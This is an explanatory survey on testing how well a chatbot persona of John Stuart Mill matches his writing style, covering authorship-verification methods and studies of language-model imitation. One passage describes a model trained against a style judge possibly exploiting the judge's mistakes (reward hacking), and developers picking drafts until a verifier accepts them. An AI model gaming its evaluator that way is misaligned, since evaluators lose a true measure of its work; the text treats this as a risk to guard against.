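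The first set of runs still shows that a high probability can be misleading. With 50 words, Savoy's formula for converting distances into probabilities gave Matthew a 94.5 percent chance of being by the author of Luke. After the removal, it gave Acts 99.7 percent. Savoy advises readers not to rely on these probabilities, partly because the collection is small.

Passages that a persona has memorized from Mill distort the distance in the same way as the shared passages in the gospels. A tester can search for long runs of words that also occur in the corpus and delete them from the persona's answers before counting.

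Text length is a bigger problem for chatbots than for novels. Savoy cites earlier work in which attribution became unreliable when texts were clearly shorter than 5,000 words, and a persona's reply may have only 250. At the invented rate for Mill of 6 per 1,000 words, "but" would occur once or twice in such a reply. One more "but" would raise its frequency by 4 per 1,000, which is four standard deviations in the example. In 5,000 words, one more "but" adds only 0.2 per 1,000. The obvious remedy is to pool twenty replies and compare them with equally long pools of Mill's letters, but this measures only the average. A persona that was stiff in half its replies and chatty in the other half could score well even if none of them sounded like Mill.

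Sample length also limits the length of the word list. Savoy recommends a list of at least 100 words, and the best results on the Russian works came from lists of 500 or more, but each of those samples was a whole literary work. In a pool of 5,000 words, many entries on a list of 2,000 would not occur. A tester can try several lists on genuine letters, keep the one that best separates Mill from his contemporaries, and only then score the persona. Choosing the list after scoring would make it too easy to pick one that overstates the persona's resemblance to Mill.

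Differences in format can be mistaken for differences in authorship. When Iakovlev and Littvay mapped only short congressional reports, those by the most prolific analysts formed a separate group for each writer. When they added long reports and other formats, some analysts' work split into two or more groups. The researchers attribute the splits mainly to differences in length, template and standard wording. A Mill persona that answers in bullet points could likewise look unlike him because of the layout, even if its sentences were close to his.

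Both baselines should therefore be in the genre the persona writes in. If the profile came from *A System of Logic*, a genuine letter by Mill might be 1.0 away from it, and a persona's letter at the same distance should get the top score. Comparing that distance with the smaller distance between two chapters of the *Logic* would wrongly make the persona seem like a poor imitation.

Even cleaning the texts can distort the result. Pronin and Kazartsev's software deletes everything except letters of the alphabet, which is harmless in printed novels. But Mill often wrote "&" for "and" in his letters, so the same step would remove many of his uses of the word, and a persona that wrote "and" in full would seem to overuse it. The tester has to change every "&" to "and" before counting.

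## Deciding whether a text is by the same author

Authorship attribution always picks one of the candidates. If they are Mill and Thomas Carlyle, a program assigns the persona's letter to whichever man's writing is more similar. Carlyle's prose is so eccentric that almost any sober Victorian paragraph would go to Mill, and even text that resembles neither man's writing, such as a chatbot's apology, would go to one of them. A longer list of candidates makes the test harder, but the program still has to pick someone who didn't write the letter.

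Authorship verification is the stricter task of deciding whether or not a text is by Mill, so the program can reject every candidate. In *Measuring Differentiability*, Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007) defined the task as deciding, from examples of one author's writing, whether that author wrote a given long text. In *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*, Koppel and Winter (2014) reduced the task to deciding whether two documents share an author, and argued that almost any attribution problem can be reduced to questions about such pairs.

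The 2007 method, called unmasking, tests whether two texts differ in many features or only a few. A program learns to tell the disputed text from the author's known work. The researchers remove the features that helped it most, train it again, and repeat, measuring how fast its accuracy falls. Two books by one person may differ in only a few features, such as "he" and "she" in novels with different heroes, so accuracy falls quickly. Books by different authors also differ in many smaller ways, so accuracy falls more slowly. Unmasking should therefore detect a persona that has only Mill's most obvious habits, but it needs long texts, and most replies from a persona are short.

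### The impostors method

Koppel and Winter's own solution works on shorter texts. It compares the disputed text with the candidate's writing and also with texts by "impostors", people who certainly did not write it. The free software package *stylo* includes a version, and Computational Stylistics' *Authorship verification with the package 'stylo'* explains how to run it. With the default settings, the program does the following:

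1. It picks half of the words on its list at random, and half of the impostors' texts.
2. Using only those words, it checks whether the disputed text is nearer to the candidate's writing than to any of the chosen impostors' texts.
3. It repeats this 100 times with new random choices. The score is the share of rounds that the candidate wins.

The guide's example is *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel that J. K. Rowling published as Robert Galbraith. Rowling scores 1.00, while C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien score 0. Harlan Coben, a thriller writer, scores 0.34. In principle, any score above 0.5 indicates the same author, but scores near 0.5 are unreliable. The package can estimate this unreliable range by testing books of known authorship against one another. For a set of novels from the American South, the range was 0.43 to 0.55.

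The method chooses words at random for each round, so it is hard to pass by copying only a few conspicuous habits. A persona that copied only Mill's fondness for "which" would do well in rounds that included the word and badly in the others. A genuine letter should resemble his other letters in so many small ways that it does well with almost any selection of words.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on who the impostors are. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) cites tests on chat logs in which the method was 92 percent accurate when the impostors' texts were also chat logs. Accuracy fell to 74 percent with blogs and to 54 percent, barely better than guessing, with business emails or academic articles. For Mill, the impostors should be Victorians writing letters on similar subjects, for the same reason that Delta's baseline should come from his contemporaries.

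A tester can also add letters that the same language model wrote as other Victorians. If the letters it wrote as Mill are closer to the ones it wrote as Carlyle than to Mill's own, the model's habits are stronger than the ones it is imitating.

### LambdaG

Nini and colleagues' method, LambdaG, measures how much better a model of the author's grammar predicts a text than models of other people's grammar do. Software first hides the topic by replacing most words with their part of speech, keeping function words and punctuation. For example, "If they actually censor anything is another question" becomes roughly "If they ADVERB VERB anything is another NOUN".

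The software then builds a grammar model from Mill's known writing. This is a table of statistics, far simpler than a chatbot, that estimates the probability of each word, label or punctuation mark from up to nine items before it in the sentence. The software also builds 100 reference models, each from a random sample of other people's sentences, with as many sentences as the Mill model had. Each item t in the disputed text then receives a score:

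λ(t) = (1/100) · Σⱼ log [ P(t | Mill's model) / P(t | reference model j) ]

Both probabilities depend on the items before t, and Σ sums the results for all 100 reference models. The text's total is the sum of λ over all its items. A positive total means Mill's grammar predicts the text better than other people's does.

Suppose that after a semicolon Mill's model gives "but" a probability of 0.20 and every reference model gives it 0.05. The "but" then adds log 4, or 1.39, to the total. If the next item has a probability of 0.10 in Mill's model and 0.20 in the others, it adds log 0.5, or −0.69. A phrase that everybody uses equally often adds nothing. Because the total is a sum, the software can also shade each word by its contribution.

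Nini and colleagues explain the method's success with a theory of memory. People store frequent sequences of words as single units, much as they store other habits, and each person stores a different set. One academic may routinely write "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that". But these habits, like the use of function words, may not be hard for a language model to copy, even if they identify a human writer.

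LambdaG was tested against seven other verifiers on twelve collections of English texts, including emails, reviews and news, and ranked first on seven collections and second on four. Its accuracy ranged from 70.5 percent on news articles to 95.5 percent on chat logs. It was 78.2 percent accurate on scientific papers, which are probably the closest texts in the study to Mill's treatises, because they are formal and each author's two papers were nearly 16 years apart on average. Accuracy also depends on the reference texts. When the researchers used scientific papers as the reference for chat logs, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points, though it stayed above chance.

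### Learned embeddings

A researcher using Delta decides which features to count, whereas an embedding model learns what to compare. It is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position on a map. Researchers often use one called LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations). The version that Nini and colleagues tested takes short extracts from 16 parts of a text and produces 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on comments by a million Reddit users, adjusting the network so that comments by the same user landed close together and those by different users landed far apart.

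To compare two texts, a tester calculates the cosine distance between their embeddings, which depends on the angle between them and is also used in Cosine Delta. If the distance is below a threshold, the texts count as being by the same author. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set their threshold using Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. They formed 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person and 2,144 pairs by different people, and repeated this ten times with new random pairs. The average distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs, and a threshold of 0.265 separated them best.

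That figure holds for one version of LUAR and one kind of text. Another version, trained on different data, had a threshold of 0.200 on the same reviews. Mill's letters resemble neither Reddit comments nor Amazon reviews, and LUAR might give letters by two different Victorians a high similarity score just because both are so unlike its training data. A tester would have to find a new threshold using pairs of Victorian letters.

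Verifiers also do better with longer texts. The usual measure of a verifier is its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen same-author pair as more alike than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *PersonalBench* (2026), LUAR's AUC on blogs was 0.76 when each side of the pair was one post and 0.96 when each side was five posts pooled. Pooling a persona's replies therefore helps here, as it does with Delta.

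### Models trained on a single author

A language model can itself be used to test whether a text is by the same author. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch for each of eight authors, including Austen, Dickens and Twain, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For each author, they set aside one book and trained the model on 643,041 tokens from that author's other books. They did this ten times per author, with new random choices of books and passages.

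They then measured how well each model predicted the books they had set aside, using the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/n) · Σ log P(tokenₖ | the tokens before it)

where n is the number of tokens in the text. A lower loss means better prediction. The researchers stopped training each model when its loss on its own training text reached 3.0, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 5 percent (a geometric average). When they assigned each unseen book to the author whose model had the lowest loss, they were right every time.

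They also tried the method on the fifteenth Oz book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name but which scholars now credit to Ruth Plumly Thompson, who continued the series. Thompson's model predicted it better than Baum's did. Because the two writers share a setting and many characters, telling them apart is harder than separating Austen from Twain.

Some of the success came from vocabulary and subject matter. When the researchers replaced every function word with the same marker and retrained the models, the models still reliably distinguished six of the eight authors. Models trained on only the function words distinguished five. Both sets of models separated authors less clearly than models trained on the full text.

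Training from scratch solves contamination for this measure, because a model that has seen only the chosen works by Mill can't have memorized his other letters. His corpus is also more than large enough. But the perfect score is for attribution, where the method picks whichever of eight candidates has the lowest loss, so it would assign even a newspaper article to one of them. A low loss alone doesn't establish authorship either, because any model can easily predict simple, repetitive prose. LambdaG addresses this by comparing the author's model with models of many other people. Stropkay and colleagues also warn that a writer who deliberately imitates another might fool a method like theirs more easily than a traditional one.

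### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists convert a verifier's score into a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the score is equally likely whether or not the texts share an author, and a higher ratio supports shared authorship. Suppose a tester runs a verifier on 1,000 pairs of letters by the same Victorian and 1,000 pairs by different Victorians, and 240 of the same-author pairs and 30 of the different-author pairs score between 0.6 and 0.7. If an unsigned letter scores 0.65 against Mill's known letters, the likelihood ratio is 0.24 / 0.03 = 8. Researchers usually calculate the ratio from curves fitted to the scores instead of counting scores in bands.

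The ratio is not the probability that Mill wrote the letter. That also depends on the other evidence:

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR

If a historian thought there was one chance in five that Mill wrote the letter, the odds were 1 to 4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. If the letter came from a pile of a thousand of which Mill wrote only one, the odds were 1 to 999, and the same ratio gives a probability of less than 1 percent. For this reason, a forensic expert reports only the likelihood ratio and leaves the final odds to the court.

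When a model impersonates Mill, the tester already knows that Mill did not write the text, so the prior odds that he did are zero and no likelihood ratio can raise them. A ratio of 8 still describes the text, because it means Mill's own letters would get such a score eight times as often as other people's. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio in this way. A value above zero means that an imitation has passed as the author's own writing, and a value near zero is inconclusive.

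Accuracy doesn't show how strong these ratios are, so researchers also report an error score that penalizes confident mistakes. A perfect verifier scores 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1, which provides no information, scores 1. On scientific papers, LambdaG's raw totals scored 18 because they often greatly overstated the evidence. After Nini and colleagues calibrated them on other papers, the score was 0.885. The yes-or-no answers were right 78 percent of the time, but the ratios were only slightly better than no information. The score for chat logs was 0.254. A tester working with Mill's formal prose should expect weak evidence from a single text.

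### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it attributes someone else's text to the author, and a false rejection when it rejects the author's own text. Nini and colleagues' results on travel reviews show that two verifiers can be about equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. The disputed reviews averaged about 250 tokens, close to the length of a chatbot's reply. The collection had 240 same-author and 240 different-author cases, and every method in the table worked on text with the topic words hidden.

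| Verifier | Accuracy | False rejections | False acceptances | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaG | 76.0% | 60 of 240 | 55 of 240 | 3.3 |
| Impostors method | 69.4% | 125 of 240 | 22 of 240 | 5.2 |
| LUAR | 66.7% | 60 of 240 | 100 of 240 | 1.8 |

The last column shows the share of same-author cases that the verifier accepted, divided by the share of different-author cases that it accepted. Acceptance by the impostors method is the strongest evidence of shared authorship, although this method rejected more than half of the same-author cases. Acceptance by LUAR is weak evidence here, because LUAR accepted so many reviews by other people.

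General-purpose chatbots can also act as verifiers, but in 2024 they were very cautious about attributing two texts to the same author. Schmidt and colleagues asked several whether pairs of Latin passages, each about 500 words long, had the same author. With only a basic description of the task, 98 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's yes answers were correct, but it recognized only 45 percent of the same-author pairs. Instructing it to ignore the subject matter lowered the share of same-author pairs it recognized to 37 percent.

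With a stricter threshold, a verifier accepts fewer of other people's letters as Mill's but rejects more of his own. The persona's acceptance rate therefore can't be interpreted without the rates for Mill's unseen letters and his contemporaries' letters, and reports should give all three. If a verifier accepts 45 percent of the persona's letters, the persona has done poorly if the verifier accepts 95 percent of Mill's unseen letters, but very well if it accepts 48 percent of them and 9 percent of his contemporaries'.

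### From acceptance to style

Testers almost always calibrate verifiers on pairs of human texts, and a persona's writing may be unlike both the same-author and the different-author pairs. In *PersonalBench*, the average LUAR similarity was 0.756 for posts by the same blogger and 0.626 for posts by different bloggers, while a language model's imitations scored about 0.5. A likelihood ratio for such a text is an extrapolation from the calibration data, so the verifier may accept a text that isn't in the author's style.

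A rejection is ambiguous for the same reason. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and a similar model, STAR, partly detect machine writing in general. If so, these verifiers could reject a letter for a few traits of machine writing even if it has many of Mill's habits.

The false acceptance rate is measured on texts by people who were not trying to sound like Mill, so it probably understates how often a verifier would accept a deliberate but superficial imitation. A useful control is to have the same model impersonate other Victorians. If a verifier accepts the model's Carlyle as Mill nearly as often as it accepts the model's Mill, it may be responding to period vocabulary that both personas share.

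Subject matter can mislead a verifier, just as it can mislead Delta when the word list is long. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) found that distances in a version of LUAR correlated with differences in topic, though more strongly with differences in style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) acknowledges that it may be impossible to separate style from topic completely.

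Nini and colleagues built one collection to expose this weakness. It contains posts by people who used two online forums, one about statistics and one about academic life. Each same-author pair had a post from each forum, while both posts in a different-author pair came from the statistics forum. A verifier that relied on topic would therefore tend to judge same-author pairs as different and different-author pairs as the same. LUAR was 61.4 percent accurate on the original posts, and LambdaG was 87.3 percent accurate with topic words hidden. On news articles, where writers often stick to a subject, LUAR was 81.2 percent accurate, but this fell to 58.3 percent after the researchers hid the topic words. Some of that fall may have occurred because LUAR was trained on ordinary sentences, which look different from masked text. For a Mill persona, letters that Cairnes wrote to Mill about economics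 would make a good check, because a verifier that attributes them to Mill is probably responding to the economics.

The inference weakens further once a developer uses the verifier to improve the persona. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) did this openly in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, to make a model write like Twain, Austen, Dickens or Hardy. They first trained a style judge on passages from 978 books by 489 authors. Another language model had rewritten sentences in some of these passages, so the judge's training data, unlike that of most verifiers, included partly machine-written text. For authors outside the training data, training increased the average gap in similarity between same-author and different-author pairs from 0.057 to 0.406.

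Liu and colleagues then had a language model write stories, scored each with the judge, and trained the model to favour high-scoring stories, with smaller rewards for content and completeness. The finished models averaged 0.893 out of 1 for style, higher than the open models they were compared with. But Liu and colleagues had used the same judge to select examples for an earlier stage of fine-tuning, to supply the main reward, and to produce the final score. The result therefore shows that training raised the judge's score, but not how much of the increase came from writing more like Twain and how much from exploiting the judge's mistakes, known as reward hacking. Liu and colleagues knew of this risk and chose their judge partly because it seldom gave high scores to passages by the wrong author.

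A developer can weaken the evidence in this way without any training. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 5 percent of a persona's drafts, and the developer generates 20 drafts and submits the one with the best score. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Rewriting the prompt until the verifier accepts the output has a similar effect. Zeng and Nini did not test imitations refined with a verifier's feedback, and they name this as future work.

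The remedy is to keep one verifier out of development, like held-out text, and use it only for the final test. It should work differently from the one the developer used. LambdaG would be a reasonable choice for a persona tuned with LUAR, because it excludes topic words and builds its model from Mill's own sentences. The two are not fully independent, since function words can affect both. But if LUAR accepted most of the persona's letters and LambdaG rejected them, while both accepted Mill's own, the most likely explanation would be that tuning had raised the persona's LUAR score without making it write like Mill.

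## How closely current models match an individual's style

Most imitation experiments give a language model a few samples of one person's writing, ask for something new in the same style, and use an authorship verifier to test whether the result matches that style. Prompted models usually fail this test. Fine-tuned models do better, partly because they reuse the author's words. The broadest recent comparison covers models from late 2025, and newer models may do better.

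### Six models and a hundred reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara ran that comparison in December 2025 and January 2026. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers, they picked the 100 with the most consistent styles and split six reviews from each person into two sets of three. A model read one set, about 2,100 words, and then wrote a review of 600 to 900 words about a kind of product the samples didn't cover. With two sets and two prompts per reviewer, each of the six models wrote 400 reviews.

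Gupta and Ishihara measured distances with LUAR and kept their threshold of 0.265. In the full pool, the average distance was 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. The researchers selected only people whose own reviews were all within the threshold of one another, so the verifier would accept every genuine pair and a perfect imitator could have reached 100 percent. For the 100 people selected, the average distance between reviews by the same person was only 0.131.

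| Model | Average distance from the samples | Score | Accepted as the reviewer's | Exact sentence matches (simple / elaborate prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 0.41 | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | −0.03 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | −0.45 | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.458 | −0.50 | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | −0.64 | 0% | 34 / 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | −0.68 | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |

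The table uses the fidelity score introduced for Delta, calculated here from the averages for the full pool. A score of 1 matches the reviewer's own writing, and 0 matches a stranger's. Only Gemini scored clearly above 0, and its score falls to 0.30 if the baseline is the chosen reviewers' own average of 0.131. The order of the two GPT models is uncertain because GPT 5.2 Pro's published overall average, 0.435, doesn't match the 0.458 in the table, which comes from its averages for the two prompts.

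Four models wrote reviews that were further from the target reviewer's style than another human reviewer's would typically be. This is more likely because their reviews share traits of machine writing that put them far from any human's than because the models misread the samples badly enough to move away from the target. In Gupta and Ishihara's plot of the embeddings, the reviews by these four models were mostly separate from all the human ones.

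A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained a program to tell whether a person or one of the six models had written a review, and it was correct about 87 percent of the time. Each model therefore kept recognizable habits while imitating 100 different people. But some of those habits may be trivial. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the program's most useful clues, and several were counted as two separate clues, probably because the software treated curly and straight apostrophes as different characters. Making the apostrophes uniform before testing a Mill persona would avoid this problem.

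*Voice Under Revision* (2026) also found a pull toward a common style. When three models rewrote people's personal narratives, all three moved the texts toward a similar region of a stylistic map, and the rewrites varied less than the originals.

The prompt made little difference. The simple version instructed the model to learn the reviewer's style and write a new review. The elaborate version also mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and instructed the model not to copy sentences or phrases. For five of the models, the average distance changed by less than 0.02. Grok did worse with the elaborate prompt, with its average distance rising from 0.447 to 0.532. But the elaborate prompt added only a few lines of general advice, so these results are weak evidence about what careful prompting could achieve.

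### Copying

A model can get close to someone's style by copying that person's sentences, and embeddings don't distinguish copying from imitation. Gupta and Ishihara therefore compared each generated review with the three samples the model had read. For a human baseline, they compared each reviewer's first three reviews with the other three.

They counted sentences that matched exactly, and measured looser reuse with the Jaccard score:

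J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of three-word sequences in two sentences. The score is the number of sequences the sentences share, divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and a generated review contained "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The first sentence has seven three-word sequences and the second has eight. They share five, so the score is 5 / (7 + 8 − 5) = 0.5.

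Gemini's reviews contained 743 exact matches with the simple prompt and 690 with the elaborate one, or between three and four per review. The human baseline was 58, about one for every five reviews. The highest Jaccard score for each reviewer averaged 0.33 for the human reviews and above 0.90 for Gemini. Gemini copied nearly as much when instructed not to.

Gupta and Ishihara conclude that Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Gemini was also the only model whose imitations were significantly closer when they shared more words with the samples. Deleting the copied sentences and measuring the rest again would test this more directly. Claude may have been the better imitator in the ordinary sense, since it came second with very little copying, but the verifier accepted only 2.5 percent of its reviews.

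Claude and the two GPT models reused fewer sentences than the reviewers repeated from their own work. Less reuse isn't necessarily better, because people have stock phrases and a model that avoids all of them leaves out part of the style. A prompt that forbids any reuse may therefore make an imitation worse. A Mill persona's output should overlap with his letters about as much as one genuine batch of them overlaps with another.

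In the same experiment, the models imitated reviewers more closely when a person's six reviews were more alike. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude, and only DeepSeek's, at 0.23, was not statistically significant. How much a person's style differed from other people's had no reliable effect.

Some of the effect of consistency may come from the measurement itself. If LUAR places someone's reviews far apart, no single new text can be close to all of them. Still, the result suggests giving a persona samples from one genre and period.

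### Emails, text messages and tweets

Zeng and Nini tried much more varied prompts in March 2026, though on an older model, GPT-4o. They used emails by 76 employees of the energy company Enron, text and chat messages by 46 people, and tweets by 60. In each genre they chose one text by one person and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of each of the others, so the content stayed the same across targets.

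The simplest of the four prompts was a single sentence plus a sample of the target's writing. In another, GPT-4o first wrote its own detailed instructions for imitating that person. A third told it to act as an expert mimic and gave it a checklist that included punctuation, rare words and occasional errors. In the most elaborate, GPT-4o proposed three plans, voted on them, wrote five drafts from the winning plan and voted on the drafts.

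Zeng and Nini ran six verifiers on the imitated texts, including LambdaG, LUAR and a version of the impostors method, and converted the scores to log likelihood ratios. Most of the ratios were evidence against the target's authorship, though one neural verifier, AdHominem, gave inconclusive results. The evidence against authorship was strongest for the imitated tweets and weakest for the imitated emails. No prompt did consistently better than the others, so planning and voting had no reliable advantage over a one-sentence instruction.

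They also compared how often each verifier rejected the imitations with how often it rejected genuine texts by the wrong person. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected the imitations slightly less often in all three genres, so GPT-4o may have picked up a little of each person's grammar. LUAR and STAR rejected the imitations more often. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69 percent higher for imitations than for genuine emails by the wrong employee. Since a rate can't exceed 100 percent, LUAR must have rejected at most about 59 percent of those genuine emails, so it was poor at telling employees apart.

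Zeng and Nini explain this partly by the variety of GPT-4o's vocabulary. They cut all texts to the same length and measured how far a compression program could shrink them, the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), and the entropy:

H = −Σ p(w) · log p(w)

where p(w) is the share of the text made up by word w. Entropy is higher when a text spreads its words more evenly over a larger vocabulary. GPT-4o's imitations had higher type-token ratios and entropy than the targets' own writing in all three genres, and they compressed less well. People repeat favourite words and constructions, and some verifiers work by looking for those repetitions.

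The explanation is plausible, but Zeng and Nini haven't tested it directly. They used GPT-4o's default settings, which affect how varied its wording is, and suggest changing these in future work. The choice of source text may matter too, because an unusually varied original would tend to produce varied rewrites. A tester can easily check how varied a Mill persona's wording is by comparing the type-token ratio of its letters with that of Mill's letters, after cutting them to equal lengths.

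Some attacks can fool verifiers. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which more strategic attacks with open models succeeded at impersonation up to 78 percent of the time. The results from ordinary prompts therefore reflect what a casual user gets, and a determined developer could achieve more.

### Fine-tuning on an author's books

A model that trains on hundreds of passages has a better chance of learning an author's habits, but also more text to memorize. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, tried to teach a model an author's style without the subject matter. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and 400 training passages of about 700 words from each of 30 Project Gutenberg authors, including Jack London, Oscar Wilde and the Victorian liberal John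 Morley.

Their method, EDITORS, has three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini rewrites every passage as a list of plain factual statements, which keep the content and lose most of the style.
2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of Llama on those statements. The changes that this training makes reveal which directions in the model's internal activity carry content.
3. They remove those directions and fine-tune Llama on the original passages. It then has to rely more on what is left, which should include the style.

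At any point inside the model, a list of numbers x represents the text. If the columns of the matrix V are the content directions, step 3 replaces x with

x′ = x − V·Vᵀ·x

This subtracts the part of x that lies along those directions. Some content remains because the method removes only a limited number of directions, and only in certain parts of the model.

The researchers then asked for passages in each author's style on seven short themes, such as a stranded group working together to survive. Six classifiers each assigned every passage to one of the 30 authors by style. The researchers measured copying with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of a passage's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the author's training text. Two language models judged whether the passage followed the theme.

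| Method | Attributed to the intended author | Followed the theme (0–100) | BLEU with training text | Longest copied run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8% | 99.9 | 16.5 | 39 characters |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3% | 59.6 | 47.2 | 51 characters |
| EDITORS | 55.1% | 68.2 | 27.4 | 44 characters |

Random guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time, so the models learned something about the authors from fine-tuning. EDITORS did better than ordinary fine-tuning on every measure in the table. Another method, ASTRAPOP, did fairly well on style, at 46.0 percent, but its output was almost always off theme and once copied 1,934 consecutive characters from the training text.

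A high BLEU score doesn't always mean that a model has copied long passages. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 47.2, but its longest exact copy was 51 characters, perhaps ten words. Much of the overlap must have come from short phrases, some of which any writer of the period would use. Scoring genuine passages from the author's other books would show how much overlap is normal.

In a version of the experiment without themes, the six classifiers attributed 56.5 percent of EDITORS' passages to the intended author. The same kinds of classifier averaged about 62 percent on genuine passages from books they had not been trained on, so the imitations seem to come close to the genuine passages in style.

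That conclusion is too generous. One classifier, BertAA, recognized 67 percent of the imitations but only 43 percent of the genuine passages, even though an imitation can't be more like Jack London's writing than his own work is. The likely reason is that the classifiers and the imitating model learned from the same books, while the genuine test passages came from different ones. A model that reproduced the style of those particular books would score very well. Four of the six classifiers were also built with the EDITORS method itself.

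Wang and colleagues also tried two independent judges, which attributed 22.7 and 19.5 percent of EDITORS' passages to the intended author, compared with 7.8 and 11.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. These results support the ranking, but they can't show how close any of the imitations came, because the judges correctly attributed only 11.7 and 5.0 percent of genuine passages.

None of these measures detects dull or clumsy prose, so a passage can do well on style and originality without being well written. The researchers describe a fluency score, in which GPT-4o mini grades each passage from 0 to 100, but they don't report it in their results tables. A short excerpt from one of their sample passages, in the style of Jack London, contains "I was tired" three times. All four classifiers applied to the passage attributed it to London, and its longest copied run was six words.

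*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study concerned with copyright, also found that fine-tuning raised scores for writing style and narrative voice from low or moderate to nearly 1, the maximum, in both English and Dutch. The evaluation measures how closely the output tracks an author's own creation. A high score may therefore concern a publisher, but it is welcome in a persona of a long-dead philosopher, provided that the model hasn't just recited the text.

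### Famous authors and a skilled human imitator

A model can attempt a famous author's style without any samples. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) had three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrite 96 short texts about a bus journey in Paris. The prompt named Marcel Proust, Louis-Ferdinand Céline or Marguerite Yourcenar, along with one of that author's books. A classifier trained on genuine excerpts then assigned each rewrite to one of the three authors, using sequences of three to five characters.

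The classifier correctly identified the author of 97 percent of the genuine excerpts it had not been trained on, and it assigned 66 percent of the imitations to the intended author. Guessing would give 33 percent in either case. The rate for imitations was highest for Mistral Large, at 76 percent, and lowest for GPT-4o, at 56 percent. With function words alone, the classifier correctly identified the author of 83 percent of the genuine excerpts and assigned 53 percent of the imitations to the intended author.

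Differences in subject matter may exaggerate the gap. Each author's genuine excerpts all came from one book, so names and places could help the classifier recognize them, whereas every imitation was about a bus. The imitations may also have kept traces of the many different styles in which the original bus texts were written.

The results for single authors are harder to interpret. Using function words, the classifier had to assign each text to one of three authors. It recognized 85 percent of GPT-4o's imitations of Yourcenar but only 26 percent of its imitations of Proust, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o may have been much better at imitating Yourcenar, or its ordinary French may be closer to her measured prose than to the other two authors', in which case the classifier would assign many of its texts to her whichever author GPT-4o was imitating.

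These figures would be easier to interpret with a human imitator for comparison, such as the Romanian writer Radu Albala. Mateiu Caragiale left a novel unfinished when he died in 1936. In the 1970s a continuation circulated that some people briefly thought might be his, until Albala revealed that he had written it to see whether it would pass as Caragiale's. Dinu, Florescu and Dinu, in *Analyzing Large Language Models' pastiche ability*, gave the unfinished novel to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each for a continuation about as long as Albala's.

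Albala, a professional writer who had set out to deceive experts, matched Caragiale's function words best, with a similarity of 0.66. The models ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, so the best of them came close to him. Their texts were still recognizable as imitations because they contained grammatical mistakes, mostly failed to follow the original's shifts between two narrators, and usually had a happy ending.

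The best classifiers also attributed the continuation to Albala. Dinu and colleagues trained several classifiers on other works by Albala and Caragiale. The most accurate, which used the frequencies of function words and other words, gave a 76 percent probability that Albala wrote the continuation. Two Romanian neural models wrongly attributed it to Caragiale, with probabilities of 56 and 59 percent. Albala had still changed his style considerably, since the continuation was closer to Caragiale's novels than any of Albala's other works were.

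One continuation by one writer is a small baseline, and comparing two of Caragiale's own novels would help show how good 0.66 is. But the result suggests that passing a verifier is very hard, so a Mill persona that fails LambdaG has failed a kind of test that a gifted human imitator might also fail.

Less skilled imitators make more obvious mistakes. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife, Debbie, and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them in the emails. Forensic linguists could still tell his writing from hers because she used semicolons in different grammatical positions. A Mill persona could make the same mistake, since adding semicolons to modern sentences is much easier than writing sentences that need them.

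### From reviewers to Mill

Results for Amazon reviewers and Enron employees probably understate how closely a model can match Mill's style. The models had only a few samples from the reviewers, while they have almost certainly trained on much of Mill. A developer can also put dozens of his letters in the prompt or fine-tune on whole volumes. Genre should also help. Gupta and Ishihara cite Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), who found that models imitated news articles and emails better than blogs and forum posts, and Mill's prose is nearer to the formal end of that range.

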